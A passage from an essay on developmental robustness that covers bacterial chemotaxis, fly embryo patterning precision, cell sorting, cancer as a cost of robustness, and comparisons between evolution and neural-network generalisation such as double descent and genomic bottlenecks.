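Barkai and Leibler tested it in computer simulations in 1997, changing all the rates at random thousands of times. Adaptation often stayed nearly exact even when the combined change reached a factor of ten thousand or more. Alon and colleagues then engineered living bacteria to control the amount of CheR. Between 0.4 and 5.7 times the normal amount, the ratio of the tumbling rates before and after the stimulus stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, with no clear trend. Over the same range, the tumbling rate itself rose from 0.19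 to 0.65 per second, and the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to one. Their paper, *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), attributes the stability of the ratio to the structure of the network. The experiment is good evidence that robustness is specific, because the same changes in CheR that barely affected the ratio substantially altered the tumbling rate and the adaptation time.

### How a fly embryo places its parts

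A bacterium's circuit need not have a counterpart in embryos. In the fly, the Bicoid gradient is an obvious place to look for feedback, because the boundaries it sets shift with the dose. Gregor, Tank and colleagues (2007), in *Probing the Limits to Positional Information*, halved the dose of the gene in flies whose Bicoid carried a fluorescent label. The concentration halved all along the embryo, and they saw no sign of compensation. With a decay length of 100 micrometres, halving the dose would move a boundary at a fixed threshold by 100 × ln 2, or 69 micrometres, about a seventh of the embryo's length. The embryo therefore does not correct the dose of Bicoid, at least at this stage, so it must either receive nearly the same dose each time or correct the effects later.

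Gregor and colleagues first worked out how precisely the embryo must specify position. Two to three hours after fertilisation, the embryo is about 500 micrometres long, and its nuclei, which are only then becoming separate cells, sit about 8 micrometres apart. Neighbouring nuclei already differ in gene activity, so position must be accurate to 1–2% of the embryo's length. Bicoid concentration falls by only about 10% from one nucleus to the next, which near the middle of the embryo is a difference of 70 molecules in a nucleus containing about 690.

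Molecules reach a gene by random collisions, which limits how accurately the gene's activity can reflect their concentration. The smallest possible relative error is about

1/√(D·s·c·T),

where D is how fast the molecules diffuse, s the size of the binding site, c the concentration and T the time over which the cell averages. With the fly's values, an error of 10% requires nearly two hours, which is almost all the time available. Averaging over neighbours is much quicker. A protein that spreads between nuclei could combine the signals of about 50 of them in four minutes, and would bring the error down to 10% in about three. The data fit this explanation. Random errors in Hunchback, a protein whose gene Bicoid switches on, were correlated across about five nuclei, as averaging would predict.

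The measured precision was close to this limit. Hunchback levels reflected the Bicoid concentration to within about 10%. The concentration at a given place varied by 10–20% among 15 living embryos, though some of that variation was measurement error. Because the gradient is exponential, a 10% error in concentration corresponds to a position error of 10% of the decay length, which is 10 micrometres, or 2% of the embryo's length.

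Other biologists had concluded the opposite. *Getting the Measure of Positional Information* describes an earlier comparison of many embryos, in which Bicoid varied a great deal but the edge of the Hunchback region hardly varied. *Gene Expression Noise in Spatial Patterning* reports that this edge varies two to seven times less than the matching Bicoid concentration, which suggests that something downstream corrects an imprecise signal. Gregor and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data. The original analysis had scaled every embryo to the same peak, so any variation at the peak appeared as variation in the middle. When they scaled each embryo to best fit the average profile, the variation fell to about 10%. This scaling necessarily makes embryos look more alike, so the living embryos, which didn't need it, are better evidence. A later measurement, in *Transcription factor clusters as information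 transfer agents*, found 14 ± 4% variation in nuclear Bicoid.

Lucchetta, Vincent and Ismagilov (2008) reported in *A Precise Bicoid Gradient Is Nonessential during Cycles 11–13 for Precise Patterning* that embryos could do without a precise gradient during three rounds of nuclear division shortly before the pattern appears. Wieschaus's embryos, however, suggest that Bicoid can position boundaries fairly precisely on its own. With Bicoid as the only varying signal, boundaries in the front half had an error of 1.8% of the embryo's length, against 1.2% in normal embryos. Further back, where gene activity changes more gradually with position, the error was 4%. Removing *hunchback* and *knirps*, two of the genes that supposedly correct errors, moved some boundaries slightly but did not make them more variable.

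Bicoid and the other maternal signals act on the gap genes, the main ones being *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. The gap genes then place the stripes of the pair-rule genes, which are the first outline of the fly's segments. The level of a single gap gene is often not enough to locate a cell. *Krüppel*, for example, is most active in the middle of the embryo, so a medium level fits a place on either side of the peak. *Positional information, in bits* (2012) calculated that the four genes together specify position to about 1% of the embryo's length. Even then, the ranges of possible positions for neighbouring cells overlap slightly, so a few cells may lack a unique identity.

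This information matters only if the embryo uses it, and Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal decoding of information from a genetic network*, devised a clever test. They measured the four gap genes along normal embryos and calculated, for any combination of levels, the probability that it came from each position. Since nuclei are spread evenly along the embryo, Bayes' rule makes this simple:

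P(position | levels) ∝ P(levels | position).

They then removed one or two of the maternal signals, measured the gap genes again and applied the table from the normal embryos unchanged. If a mutant nucleus has the combination of gap gene levels normally found 75% of the way along the embryo, the stripe that normally forms there should appear wherever that nucleus is.

Almost all the predictions for 57 sharp stripes in six kinds of mutant were right to within the variation between embryos. In embryos without Bicoid, nuclei 23% of the way from the front had gap gene levels typical of nuclei 75% of the way back in normal embryos, and a copy of the seventh and last stripe appeared near the front, as predicted. The method failed to predict three stripes and predicted two that did not form. It also correctly predicted that some mutants would vary in their number of stripes, which normal embryos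 almost never do.

That last result matches Waddington's observation but suggests a different explanation. Waddington thought that ordinary animals vary less because later steps push development back onto its usual course. Petkova and colleagues found that the gap genes were already precise enough in normal embryos to fix the number of stripes, and that losing a maternal signal made them noisier. The result is also hard to reconcile with Levin's view, because nuclei near the front of the mutant embryo responded to a familiar combination in the usual way and put a rear stripe in the wrong place, instead of adapting to their unusual surroundings. But the experiment covers only the first few hours of one insect. Much of the evidence for such precision comes from a single group of collaborators around Princeton, and *Precision of morphogen gradients in neural tube development* notes that researchers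 have measured the precision of gradients in detail in only a few systems. If development is reliable because its inputs are precise, biologists still have to explain how a mother deposits nearly the same amount of Bicoid RNA in every egg.

### Cells that sort themselves and stop moving

Even a precise pattern can lose its shape once cells start to move. One remedy is cell sorting. In the 1950s Philip Townes and Johannes Holtfreter separated the cells of amphibian embryos and mixed them, and the cells sorted themselves back into layers, with future skin on the outside. Malcolm Steinberg later explained this by differences in how strongly the cells stick to one another, much as oil separates from water.

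A small calculation shows how this works. Give each contact between two cells an energy cost, J, that is low where they stick together well. Cells of types A and B separate if

J_AB − (J_AA + J_BB)/2

is positive. Let J_AA = 4, J_BB = 10 and J_AB = 11, so that the expression equals 4. Exchanging two mixed contacts for one A–A and one B–B contact lowers the total cost from 22 to 14. Random jostling will therefore tend to move a stray A cell towards other A cells and keep it there. If J_AB were 6, the expression would be −1 and the cells would stay mixed. Sorting corrects misplaced cells but not wrong numbers of cells, so if noise has made 60% of them type A when 50% would be right, the outcome is a tidy tissue of the wrong proportions.

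Cells can also stop moving once they are in place. Devlin, Ganley and Takeuchi studied this in a computer model of a flat sheet of tissue (*Cell differentiation can underpin the reproducibility of morphogenesis*, 2026). Each simulated embryo began with 64 cells that shared one gene regulatory network, which controlled how strongly the cells stuck together, how stiff they were and which morphogens they released. In every generation, the 15 embryos out of 60 with the most complicated shapes left offspring, some with a mutation. Selection did not depend on whether a shape came out the same each time.

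Of 126 evolutionary runs, 90 produced complicated shapes. Devlin and colleagues grew each of these shapes 60 times with different random movements. Nineteen came out much the same every time, 65 varied widely and six fell in between. In all but one of the 65 variable shapes, cells could switch back and forth between moving and staying still, so a chance switch could start a new bulge or split an existing one. When they forced three stationary cells to start moving, a new bulge formed.

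In all 19 reliable shapes, moving cells stayed separate from stationary ones, nearly always through a one-way change. At the border between the two groups, cells that moved and divided turned into cells that did neither. The stationary cells also guided the moving ones. When the experimenters grew 30 types of moving cell without stationary cells, 26 never made the change, and the isolated cells moved equally in all directions. Differentiation, which biologists usually explain as a way to make specialised tissues, may therefore also hold a growing shape in place.

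The model has no third dimension and no cells with distinct front and back ends, so it can't form a tube, and its shapes branch at most once. Its results support the mechanists' claim that reliability depends on a specific arrangement, but they also complicate the word "evolved". About a fifth of the complicated shapes were reliable although selection had never rewarded reliability, so a mechanism that protects development need not have evolved for that purpose. (Simulated gene networks raise the same issue about canalisation.)

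### The price of protection

Doyle and his colleagues describe organisms and advanced machines as "robust yet fragile", meaning that protection against common disturbances leaves them exposed to rare ones. The feedback loop above shows how this can happen. Suppose that something outside the cell regularly pushes x up and down, with a = 2 and b = 1. If the push repeats every 60 units of time, x moves only about one nineteenth as far as it would without feedback. If it repeats every four units, x moves about 1.8 times as far, because the correction arrives after the disturbance has reversed and adds to it. A theorem that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 implies that, for loops of this kind, the total reduction at some frequencies equals the total amplification at others, measured on a logarithmic scale.

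Bode's theorem covers one loop, and a body can add a second mechanism where the first is weak. But every mechanism uses materials and energy. Suppose a disturbance occurs in a fraction f of lives and reduces offspring by a fraction s in those lives, while protection against it reduces offspring by a fraction k in every life. Selection favours the protection only if f·s is greater than k. If protection reduces offspring by 0.1%, selection favours it against a disturbance that halves offspring in one life in ten, but not against one that does so in one life in 100,000. Protection against everything might not even be useful to a lineage. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* points out that organisms resist specific perturbations but can still change greatly through a few mutations, which evolution requires.

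Cancer is the usual example of the drawbacks of robustness. On the standard account, it begins when a cell acquires mutations that affect growth, repair or cell death. Its descendants multiply, mutate further and compete, and those that grow fastest take over. One of the body's defences is that cells carry two copies of most genes. In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson used this to explain retinoblastoma, a childhood cancer of the eye. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three million cells has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a given copy of the protective gene. A child born with two working copies would have, on average, 0.000003 cells that lack both, and a child who inherits one broken copy would have three. In reality, most children who inherit a broken copy develop tumours, often in both eyes, while other children seldom do. The spare copy protects cells very well against single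 mutations, but it also means that the loss of one copy goes unnoticed until the other is lost too.

Repair relies on abilities that tumours also use. Replacing worn-out cells requires cells that can divide, and healing wounds requires cells that can migrate and attract new blood vessels. Kitano argued that tumours are themselves robust systems, because their cells differ from one another and a drug that kills most of them may spare a few. Adult *C. elegans* avoids much of the danger of cancer because its body cells no longer divide, but it can't replace them either. Planarians combine constant cell division with resistance to cancer, so evolution has at least once produced a much better balance between repair and cancer risk than ours.

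Levin sees cancer as defection. In healthy tissue, neighbouring cells share electrical and chemical signals through small channels. Levin argues that this lets them act together towards large goals, in the cybernetic sense, such as keeping an organ in shape. In his account, a cell that loses these connections returns to the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. In the standard account, cancer cells are also cheats that benefit at the body's expense, but the cause is their mutations. Levin puts more weight on the lost connections, and expects that restoring them could make a cell behave normally again even if its mutations remain.

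Two experiments give this some support. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected cells from a mouse tumour into early mouse embryos and obtained healthy mice whose normal tissues came partly from the tumour. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin gave frog tadpoles a cancer-causing gene and also altered the voltage across the affected cells' membranes. Fewer tadpoles developed tumour-like growths, although the cells still made plenty of the harmful protein. But the mouse tumour was an unusual kind whose cells resemble those of an early embryo. The standard account is also consistent with both results, because mutant genes act through signalling pathways that also respond to a cell's neighbours. That account also explains why the same genes are damaged in many tumours, and why imatinib, a drug that blocks a single mutant protein, controls chronic myeloid leukaemia in most patients. The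 tadpoles' growths began with an added cancer gene, so that experiment is better evidence about what can restrain a damaged cell than about what makes a cell cancerous.

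## The view that evolution and network training generalise in the same way

The feedback circuit that steadies a bacterium's tumbling rate works across a very wide range of food concentrations, probably including some that none of the cell's ancestors met. Selection produced a circuit that works beyond the cases that shaped it, which is also what engineers want from a trained network. A third group of researchers thinks this resemblance is no coincidence, because they regard natural selection as a learning process in which a lineage, like a network, can either memorise its past or generalise from it. If they are right, it is a mistake to contrast embryos with networks on the grounds that embryos improvise and networks memorise.

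In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Steven Frank (2026) gives the example of a nervous system that recognises snakes. It might respond only to the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or to features that all snakes share. Where rattlesnakes are the only snakes, both responses protect the animal equally well. If the animal's descendants move somewhere with cobras, the narrow response fails.

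### Selection as a form of training

Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, treats a gene regulatory network as a circuit that takes in signals and produces a response. Each element of network training then has a counterpart in evolution:

| Network training | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Weights (parameters) | Regulatory connections, their strengths and thresholds |
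| Training examples | Past environments |
| Error on the training examples | Poor fitness in those environments |
| Training method | Natural selection |
| New examples | Environments the lineage has not met |

Part of this correspondence is exact. If a type makes up a fraction xᵢ of a population and has fitness fᵢ, selection changes its share to

xᵢ · fᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ · fⱼ.

In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) use the fact that this equation has the same form as Bayes' rule. Types correspond to hypotheses, and a type's fitness corresponds to the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis. If two equally common types have fitness 1.2 and 0.8, one round of selection changes their shares to 60% and 40%. Two equally credible hypotheses also move to 60% and 40% after evidence that is 1.5 times as probable under the first as under the second. The equation describes how selection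 changes the proportions of existing types, but not how mutation produces new ones.

The last row of the table is a looser match, because held-back examples resemble the training set, while a new environment may be unlike those in which a species evolved. A result about held-back examples may not apply to a forest species in a desert.

### Why error can fall twice

As a model gains parameters, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, which is known as double descent. Statisticians long expected only a trade-off between models too simple to capture a pattern and models that overfit. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) illustrates double descent by fitting 20 data points with polynomials, which are curves that can bend more as their degree rises. The error on new data falls until about degree 5, then rises to a peak near degree 20, the interpolation threshold, where the curve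 has just enough parameters to pass through every point. With more parameters the error falls again, and at degree 50 it is lower than at the peak.

A very small case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that a model multiplies each of d input features by a weight and adds up the results. It has one training example, whose answer y is pure noise. Many sets of weights may reproduce y exactly, and the smallest set is

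w = y · x / |x|²,

where x is the list of features and |x|² the sum of their squares. Ordinary training that starts from zero weights finds this set. If the features are independent random numbers (normally distributed, with variance 1), the expected squared error that these weights cause on a new example is y²/|x|². With a single feature, x is sometimes close to zero, and the weight must then be huge to reproduce y. The average error is infinite. With many features, |x|² is rarely small, and for more than two features the average error is y²/(d − 2). It equals y² with three features and 0.01y² with 102.

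A model with no features would make no error here, because there is no pattern to learn. The second fall in error therefore need not go below the error of the best small model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against concluding that larger models always generalise better.

Frank reviews three explanations of double descent, which he regards as complementary. One is that when many settings fit the training data equally well, as they do beyond the threshold, training tends to arrive at simple ones, such as the smallest weights in the example above. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible settings, so a search is more likely to land on them.

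Another explanation is aliasing, in which a learner mistakes one pattern for another. A film of a fast wheel can show it turning slowly backwards, because there are too few frames to tell the two motions apart. *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024) divides error into parts due to the model's limits, missing data and aliasing. The aliasing part is normally greatest at the interpolation threshold. In Frank's biological version, circuits that respond identically in every past environment respond differently in a new one. He argues that extra connections help a circuit separate what the past environments really had in common from coincidences of history.

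The remaining explanation concerns directions in which the training data hardly varied, like the feature that happened to lie near zero. If a lineage has lived through many temperatures but almost no change in salinity, selection will have tuned its response to temperature but barely to salt, so it will make a large error in a salty environment. In Frank's account, a system with more dimensions spreads this error over many small mismatches.

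### Does evolution pass through the peak?

Statisticians often add a penalty for complexity to their models, which flattens the peak of the double descent curve. Frank expects biology to show the whole curve because organisms face a lighter penalty. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggest that ordinary precautions against overfitting may be the reason. They also doubt that the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity.

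Frank attributes the great advances in artificial intelligence to systems with far more parameters than their data have dimensions. But Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparameterised. The smaller OLMo model, for example, was trained on about 3,000 tokens for each of its weights. These models show that scale helps, but they are weak evidence about what happens beyond the interpolation threshold.

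Another reason for doubt is that a single trained network can make very different predictions from Bayes' rule. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image-recognition networks of various widths on photographs with random labels, so the best possible strategy was to give all ten labels equal probability, for a loss of 2.30. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.66 because they were confident and wrong. Averaging the predictions of eight networks trained with added noise, which approximates Bayes' rule, reduced the loss to 2.30 and removed the peak.

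A population's mean fitness, the denominator of the selection equation, is an average of the same kind. A lineage with many different genotypes could therefore avoid the peak even if each genotype alone were brittle, while a nearly uniform population would behave more like a single network. Whether the peak appears in evolution thus depends on how diverse the population is, which Frank's argument leaves out.

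Double descent can occur without a digital computer. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) built a network of 32 electronic elements that adjust themselves by a local rule. They kept the network's size fixed and varied the number of training examples. On a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, the error peaked at about five examples and fell when there were fewer. The share of wrong answers kept rising as the number of examples fell, so the score improved below five examples because the mistakes were less extreme, not because there were fewer of them. The peak appeared only after the researchers changed the training method to cope with differences between the parts. Dillavou and colleagues suggest that living systems might also benefit from having many parameters, but parts as variable as those in their network can evidently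 prevent double descent.

### Richer regulation and older circuits

Frank predicts that organisms with richer gene regulation generalise better, so yeast should outperform bacteria and multicellular organisms should outperform yeast. Other biologists have attributed evolutionary flexibility to particular kinds of organisation, including the weak linkage that Erden and Faltings want engineers to copy. Frank thinks the number of regulatory connections matters more. On this view, robustness may help indirectly, because a well-protected system can tolerate extra connections and so accumulate them.

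Frank also predicts that older circuits generalise better than recent ones. The prediction relies on a version of double descent in which a large network's error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. A young circuit might still be in the brittle middle phase. Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training can make a language model harder to fine-tune, so more training can also do harm. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and Frank's prediction is about how an unchanged circuit handles new conditions.

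Frank's article presents no new data. Comparing yeast with bacteria would not show whether its claim is right, because they differ in too many other ways. A better test would use strains of one microbe with different numbers of connections in the same regulatory circuit. Experimenters could let every strain evolve in the same set of conditions and then measure its growth in new conditions. If double descent applies, strains with just enough connections to fit the original conditions should grow worst in the new ones. A steady improvement with added connections would also be compatible with other theories.

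Testing the prediction about age is harder. Biologists can estimate a circuit's age by comparing the genomes of related species, but brittle old circuits may have disappeared, leaving only those that generalise to study. Older circuits have also faced more environments, so they have had more training data as well as more training time. Experimenters would need to compare circuits of different ages that had faced similar ranges of conditions.

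Simulations by Rappeport and Nitzan suggest the opposite. They created populations of simple functions that turned a cue from the environment into a response, with up to nine adjustable parameters, and let selection act on them for 1,000 generations with no penalty for complexity. The winning functions usually had about as many parameters as the rule that determined the best response. When that rule changed often, selection favoured functions simpler than the rule.

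Complex functions lost because their success did not last. A group's growth factor is its best member's fitness multiplied by that member's old share of the group and divided by its new share. Suppose the best member of a complex group has fitness 1.6 and its share doubles from 10% to 20%. The group's growth factor is then 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8. If the best member of a simple group has fitness 1.1 and its share rises from 10% to 11%, that group's growth factor is 1.0. The complex group has the fitter best member in this generation, but a different member will probably be best in the next.

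This implicit regularisation, a limit on complexity that comes from the learning process, does not refute Frank. The functions had at most nine parameters and were fitted to hundreds of generations of data, so they never went far beyond the interpolation threshold. They also had no built-in preference for simplicity, because Rappeport and Nitzan drew every parameter from the same distribution. Wilson criticises a textbook example for the same choice. The example seems to show that a polynomial of intermediate degree is best, but a high-degree polynomial can do better if its higher-degree terms are expected to be small. Richer regulation should therefore help only if something in biology supplies a similar preference for simplicity.

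### A small genome and a large brain

Other researchers who regard evolution as learning start from the fact that the genome is small, with about six billion bits for the whole body. According to *Lost in translation*, a common low estimate for the brain alone is 10¹⁴ bits, one for each synapse (a connection between nerve cells). By that estimate, the brain's wiring would need about 17,000 times as much information as the genome holds.

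Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate a larger shortfall in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They estimate that listing the connections among the ten billion or so neurons of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, since identifying one neuron among ten billion takes about 33 bits. The roundworm *C. elegans* has no shortfall, because its 302 neurons have only about 91,000 possible connections and its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

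The human genome must therefore specify rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours". The genome's size alone doesn't prove that these rules compress some well-adapted wiring, because chance and experience also determine many connections.

Mitchell and Cheney argue that the genome is nevertheless a compressed model of the organism, and compare it to the code of a variational autoencoder. Whereas an ordinary autoencoder's code for a picture is a fixed list of numbers, a variational one gives each number an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The decoder, which rebuilds the picture, then works from a random draw,

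z = μ + σ · ε,

where ε is random with average 0 and spread 1. Since the decoder has to produce a reasonable picture from any likely draw, similar codes come to give similar pictures. An engineer who trains the network on horses can draw a new code and obtain a horse that was not in the training set.

Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution to an encoder, the DNA sequence to the code, and development to the decoder. A single genetic variant usually has small effects on many traits, as a single number in a network's code does, yet breeders can select for one trait without changing the averages of the others. Similarly, some image generators let a user change the age of a face without changing its expression. Mitchell and Cheney think compression forces the genome to capture general features of the organism instead of incidental ones.

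They discuss three limits of the comparison. A picture decoder is complete before it receives a code, whereas an embryo builds its decoder as it grows. The variation between two pictures comes from the random draw, while much of the variation between genetically identical animals comes from noise in development. Evolution can also only keep or discard genomes according to how well the resulting bodies do, and never compresses a finished body into DNA.

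### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small code could carry a useful ability by using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. The genomic network took binary labels for two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. In each cycle, the researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's new starting weights.

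The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a version of it that scored 94% before any further training. With 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the score was 79%, against 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so the small network had encoded more than the weights' overall distribution.

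On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy at the start of training, compared with 89% after full training. In a simple video game, performance held up to about 3,500-fold compression. Both ratios are far smaller than the compression needed to fit the wiring of the human cortex into the genome.

The evidence on whether compressed networks generalise, rather than only start well, is mixed. A compressed network for digits learned to recognise clothes somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights. A compressed photograph network did better on pictures of house numbers, learning as quickly as an uncompressed one although the researchers transferred 92 times fewer values. When they transferred only the earliest layer, the compressed network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for the uncompressed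 one. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

A simulated cheetah rewarded for forward speed often learned to tumble or slide on its back when its network was uncompressed, but with 4.9-fold compression it learned only conventional ways of running. After a 50% increase in gravity, the compressed network did poorly at first but recovered faster than an uncompressed one. Compression seems to have removed solutions that depended on peculiarities of the original task. Development in these models was deterministic, but *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) extends the framework to genomes that each specify a range of possible wirings.

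### Many parameters, short descriptions

Frank credits generalisation to having many parameters, and Shuvaev and colleagues credit it to having few. Part of the conflict arises because they make different comparisons. Frank compares the number of regulatory connections with the demands of past environments, while Shuvaev and colleagues compare the genome with the brain it helps to build. A genome could have far more regulatory settings than its past environments required and still be much too small to specify every synapse.

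But the two accounts also seem to give opposite reasons for generalisation. Wilson's argument offers a way to reconcile them, because the number of parameters and the complexity of the solution are different things. One standard result about learning says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((0.69 · K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of training examples, errors run from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model, given its architecture. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a trained model with K = 1,000 has an error on new data at most 0.083 above its training error. For K = 10,000 the gap is at most 0.26, and for K = 1,000,000 the formula gives no useful limit. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Wilson reports that larger networks, once trained, can often be stored in less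 memory than smaller ones.

So a large system with a preference for simple solutions and a system with a narrow bottleneck can both end up with a short description. But a bottleneck rules out complicated solutions, whereas a preference allows them when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson demonstrates the advantage of a preference with polynomials. A degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term did at least as well as both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 one at every training set size he tried.

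A preference for simple solutions could arise in biology in two ways. Mitchell and Cheney point to the resources that connections use, which would favour simpler networks. This fits poorly with Frank's view that selection against complexity is weak. Alternatively, mutation may find simple solutions more often because many more of the possible genomes produce them. That could work without selection against complexity, but biologists would have to show that it happens in real regulatory networks. The formula also assumes that examples are drawn independently from a single source, but the successive environments in a lineage's history are not drawn this way.

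### Blind search and missing parts

One objection is that selection does not follow gradients. Ordinary training calculates which way to move each weight, whereas mutations arise without regard to whether they help. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradients throughout, and their genomic network inherited what the large network had learned, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Wilson describes evidence that gradients may not be essential to generalisation. Researchers drew a network's weights at random until they found a set that fitted the training data, and the result could generalise about as well as a network trained in the usual way. This removes one reason for doubt, but it does not show what selection does, because selection builds on earlier successes rather than guessing at random.

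Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, came closer to biology. They trained each network briefly and selected those that performed best, but passed on the weights from before the training, with random changes. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data to learn a task that involved matching items to their attributes, against 1,597 without this evolution. Before training, though, the evolved networks did no better than ordinary untrained ones, and in another task they kept a pole balanced for about five of a possible 1,000 steps. The bottleneck, by contrast, had given networks a better start but not faster learning. eLife assessed Midler and Vazquez's evidence as incomplete, and their networks still learned by gradients during each lifetime. Since evolution and later training used the same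 task, the speed-up doesn't show that selection prepares a network for new tasks.

A more serious objection is that generalising from past cases is not the same as rebuilding after damage. A network recognises unfamiliar photographs with all its weights in place, and this ability does not help it restore them if an engineer deletes a third. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested something nearer to damage by adding noise to the connections between modules of a network that performed memory tasks. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, connections generated by a small genomic network withstood the noise better than directly trained ones. The noise had the same absolute size for both kinds, although their weights differed in scale, which may account for part of the advantage. In any case, the networks tolerated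 the noise but did not repair the connections.

Nearly every cell in an embryo keeps the whole genome, a resource that these networks lack. When some cells die, the survivors still have their regulatory networks but receive different signals. The damage is therefore a new input to each surviving cell, and a circuit that responds well to new inputs could contribute to repair. Mitchell and Cheney make a similar comparison with denoising autoencoders, which turn a corrupted picture into a clean one. But engineers train those networks on corrupted pictures. The equivalent for an embryo would be damage that its ancestors survived, so the comparison gives a reason to expect repair of familiar injuries and much less reason to expect repair of unprecedented ones. Mitchell and Cheney also note that a disturbed system can settle into a state that selection never shaped, such as cancer.

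## Do embryos solve problems their ancestors never met?

Levin's claim that embryos improvise can only be tested with damage that requires a response their ancestors never needed. A synthetic drug is new to a frog, but if it only lowers the amount of some protein, an integral feedback loop will restore the protein whatever the cause.

A simulation from Levin's own laboratory illustrates how a fixed response can solve problems that no ancestor met. *Competency of the Developmental Layer Alters Evolutionary Dynamics* (Shreesha and Levin, 2022) represents an embryo as a row of 50 cells that each carry a number. The closer the numbers are to ascending order, the fitter the embryo. In some embryos, each cell compares its number with its right-hand neighbour's and swaps if the two are out of order, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Fifty different numbers can be arranged in about 3 ×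 10⁶⁴ orders, so nearly every scrambled row is one that no ancestor had. The same rule sorts them all if it has enough swaps, about 600 for a random row. But swapping cannot add a number that the row lacks.

Shreesha and Levin treat the swapping as a minimal kind of competence, but it is also a fixed routine. Reaching the right form from an unprecedented starting point is therefore compatible with both views, so the question for each experiment below is whether the repair itself had to be new.

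### Separated cells and oversized cells

In 1888 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of two-cell frog embryos with a hot needle, and the surviving cells built half-embryos. Hans Driesch expected the same result in 1891 when he shook two-cell sea urchin embryos apart. At first each isolated cell divided as though its partner were still there and formed an open half-ball. The half-balls then closed, and some survived and grew into small but complete larvae. Driesch eventually decided that no machine could do this and attributed development to a non-material agent.

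Whether part of a sea urchin embryo can form a whole larva depends on which materials it inherits from the egg. The egg contains different molecules at its top and bottom. The first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets a share of all of them. The third division cuts across, so the top and bottom cells inherit different molecules. When Sven Hörstadius separated the top and bottom halves of embryos in the 1930s, the top halves became hollow balls without a gut, and the bottom halves became ill-proportioned larvae with too much gut.

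Roux's frogs also fit this explanation. Roux had left the dead cell attached, but in 1910 J. F. McClendon removed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo, and the other built a whole embryo. If the survivor could reach a whole body by any available route, a dead neighbour should not have stopped it. The explanation does not account for proportion, however. A morphogen gradient with a fixed decay length would put its boundaries at the same distances in a small embryo as in a large one, so something must adjust the gradient to the embryo's size. Biologists have found one such mechanism in frogs, where the amount of a protein that protects the gradient depends on the embryo's size.

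Splitting is one of the most familiar kinds of damage to an early embryo. Three or four human births in a thousand produce identical twins, which develop from a split embryo, and nine-banded armadillos normally bear identical quadruplets. Split mammalian embryos are therefore a weak example of success from a novel starting state, although Shreesha and Levin give them as one.

Extra sets of chromosomes are a rarer problem. In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser, a biologist at Princeton, chilled or heated newly fertilised newt eggs, which made some of them keep chromosomes they would normally discard. Some of the larvae had three, four or five sets instead of two. A cell's volume is roughly proportional to its number of chromosome sets, yet these larvae and their organs were about the normal size. A cell with five sets has about 2.5 times the normal volume, so an organ of normal size has room for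 only 40% as many cells. Fankhauser reported in 1945 that the larvae adjusted the number and shape of their cells, and his cross-sections of kidney tubules showed fewer, larger cells around a channel of ordinary width.

Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, describes cells so large that a single one wraps around itself to form the tubule. Levin takes this to mean that the tissue switches to a different molecular mechanism, bending one cell instead of coordinating many, to reach the same large-scale shape. But Fankhauser worked from sections of dead tissue and could not identify the molecular mechanisms in either kind of tubule. Cells in ordinary tubes also bend, as the wedge-shaped cells of the neural tube do, so a very large cell may just do more of what every cell in the wall already does. Signals and tension that act over distances, regardless of the number of cells, would produce this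 result, but they don't explain what sets the width of the channel.

Newts had also met this problem before. Fankhauser found larvae with extra chromosome sets among untreated newts, and salamander species differ about tenfold in genome size, and therefore in cell size. The compensation was also incomplete. In 1955, Fankhauser and colleagues reported that larvae with three chromosome sets learned a maze less well than ordinary larvae. Not all embryos can compensate this way, since human embryos with three sets almost always die before birth.

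### Faces that partly correct themselves

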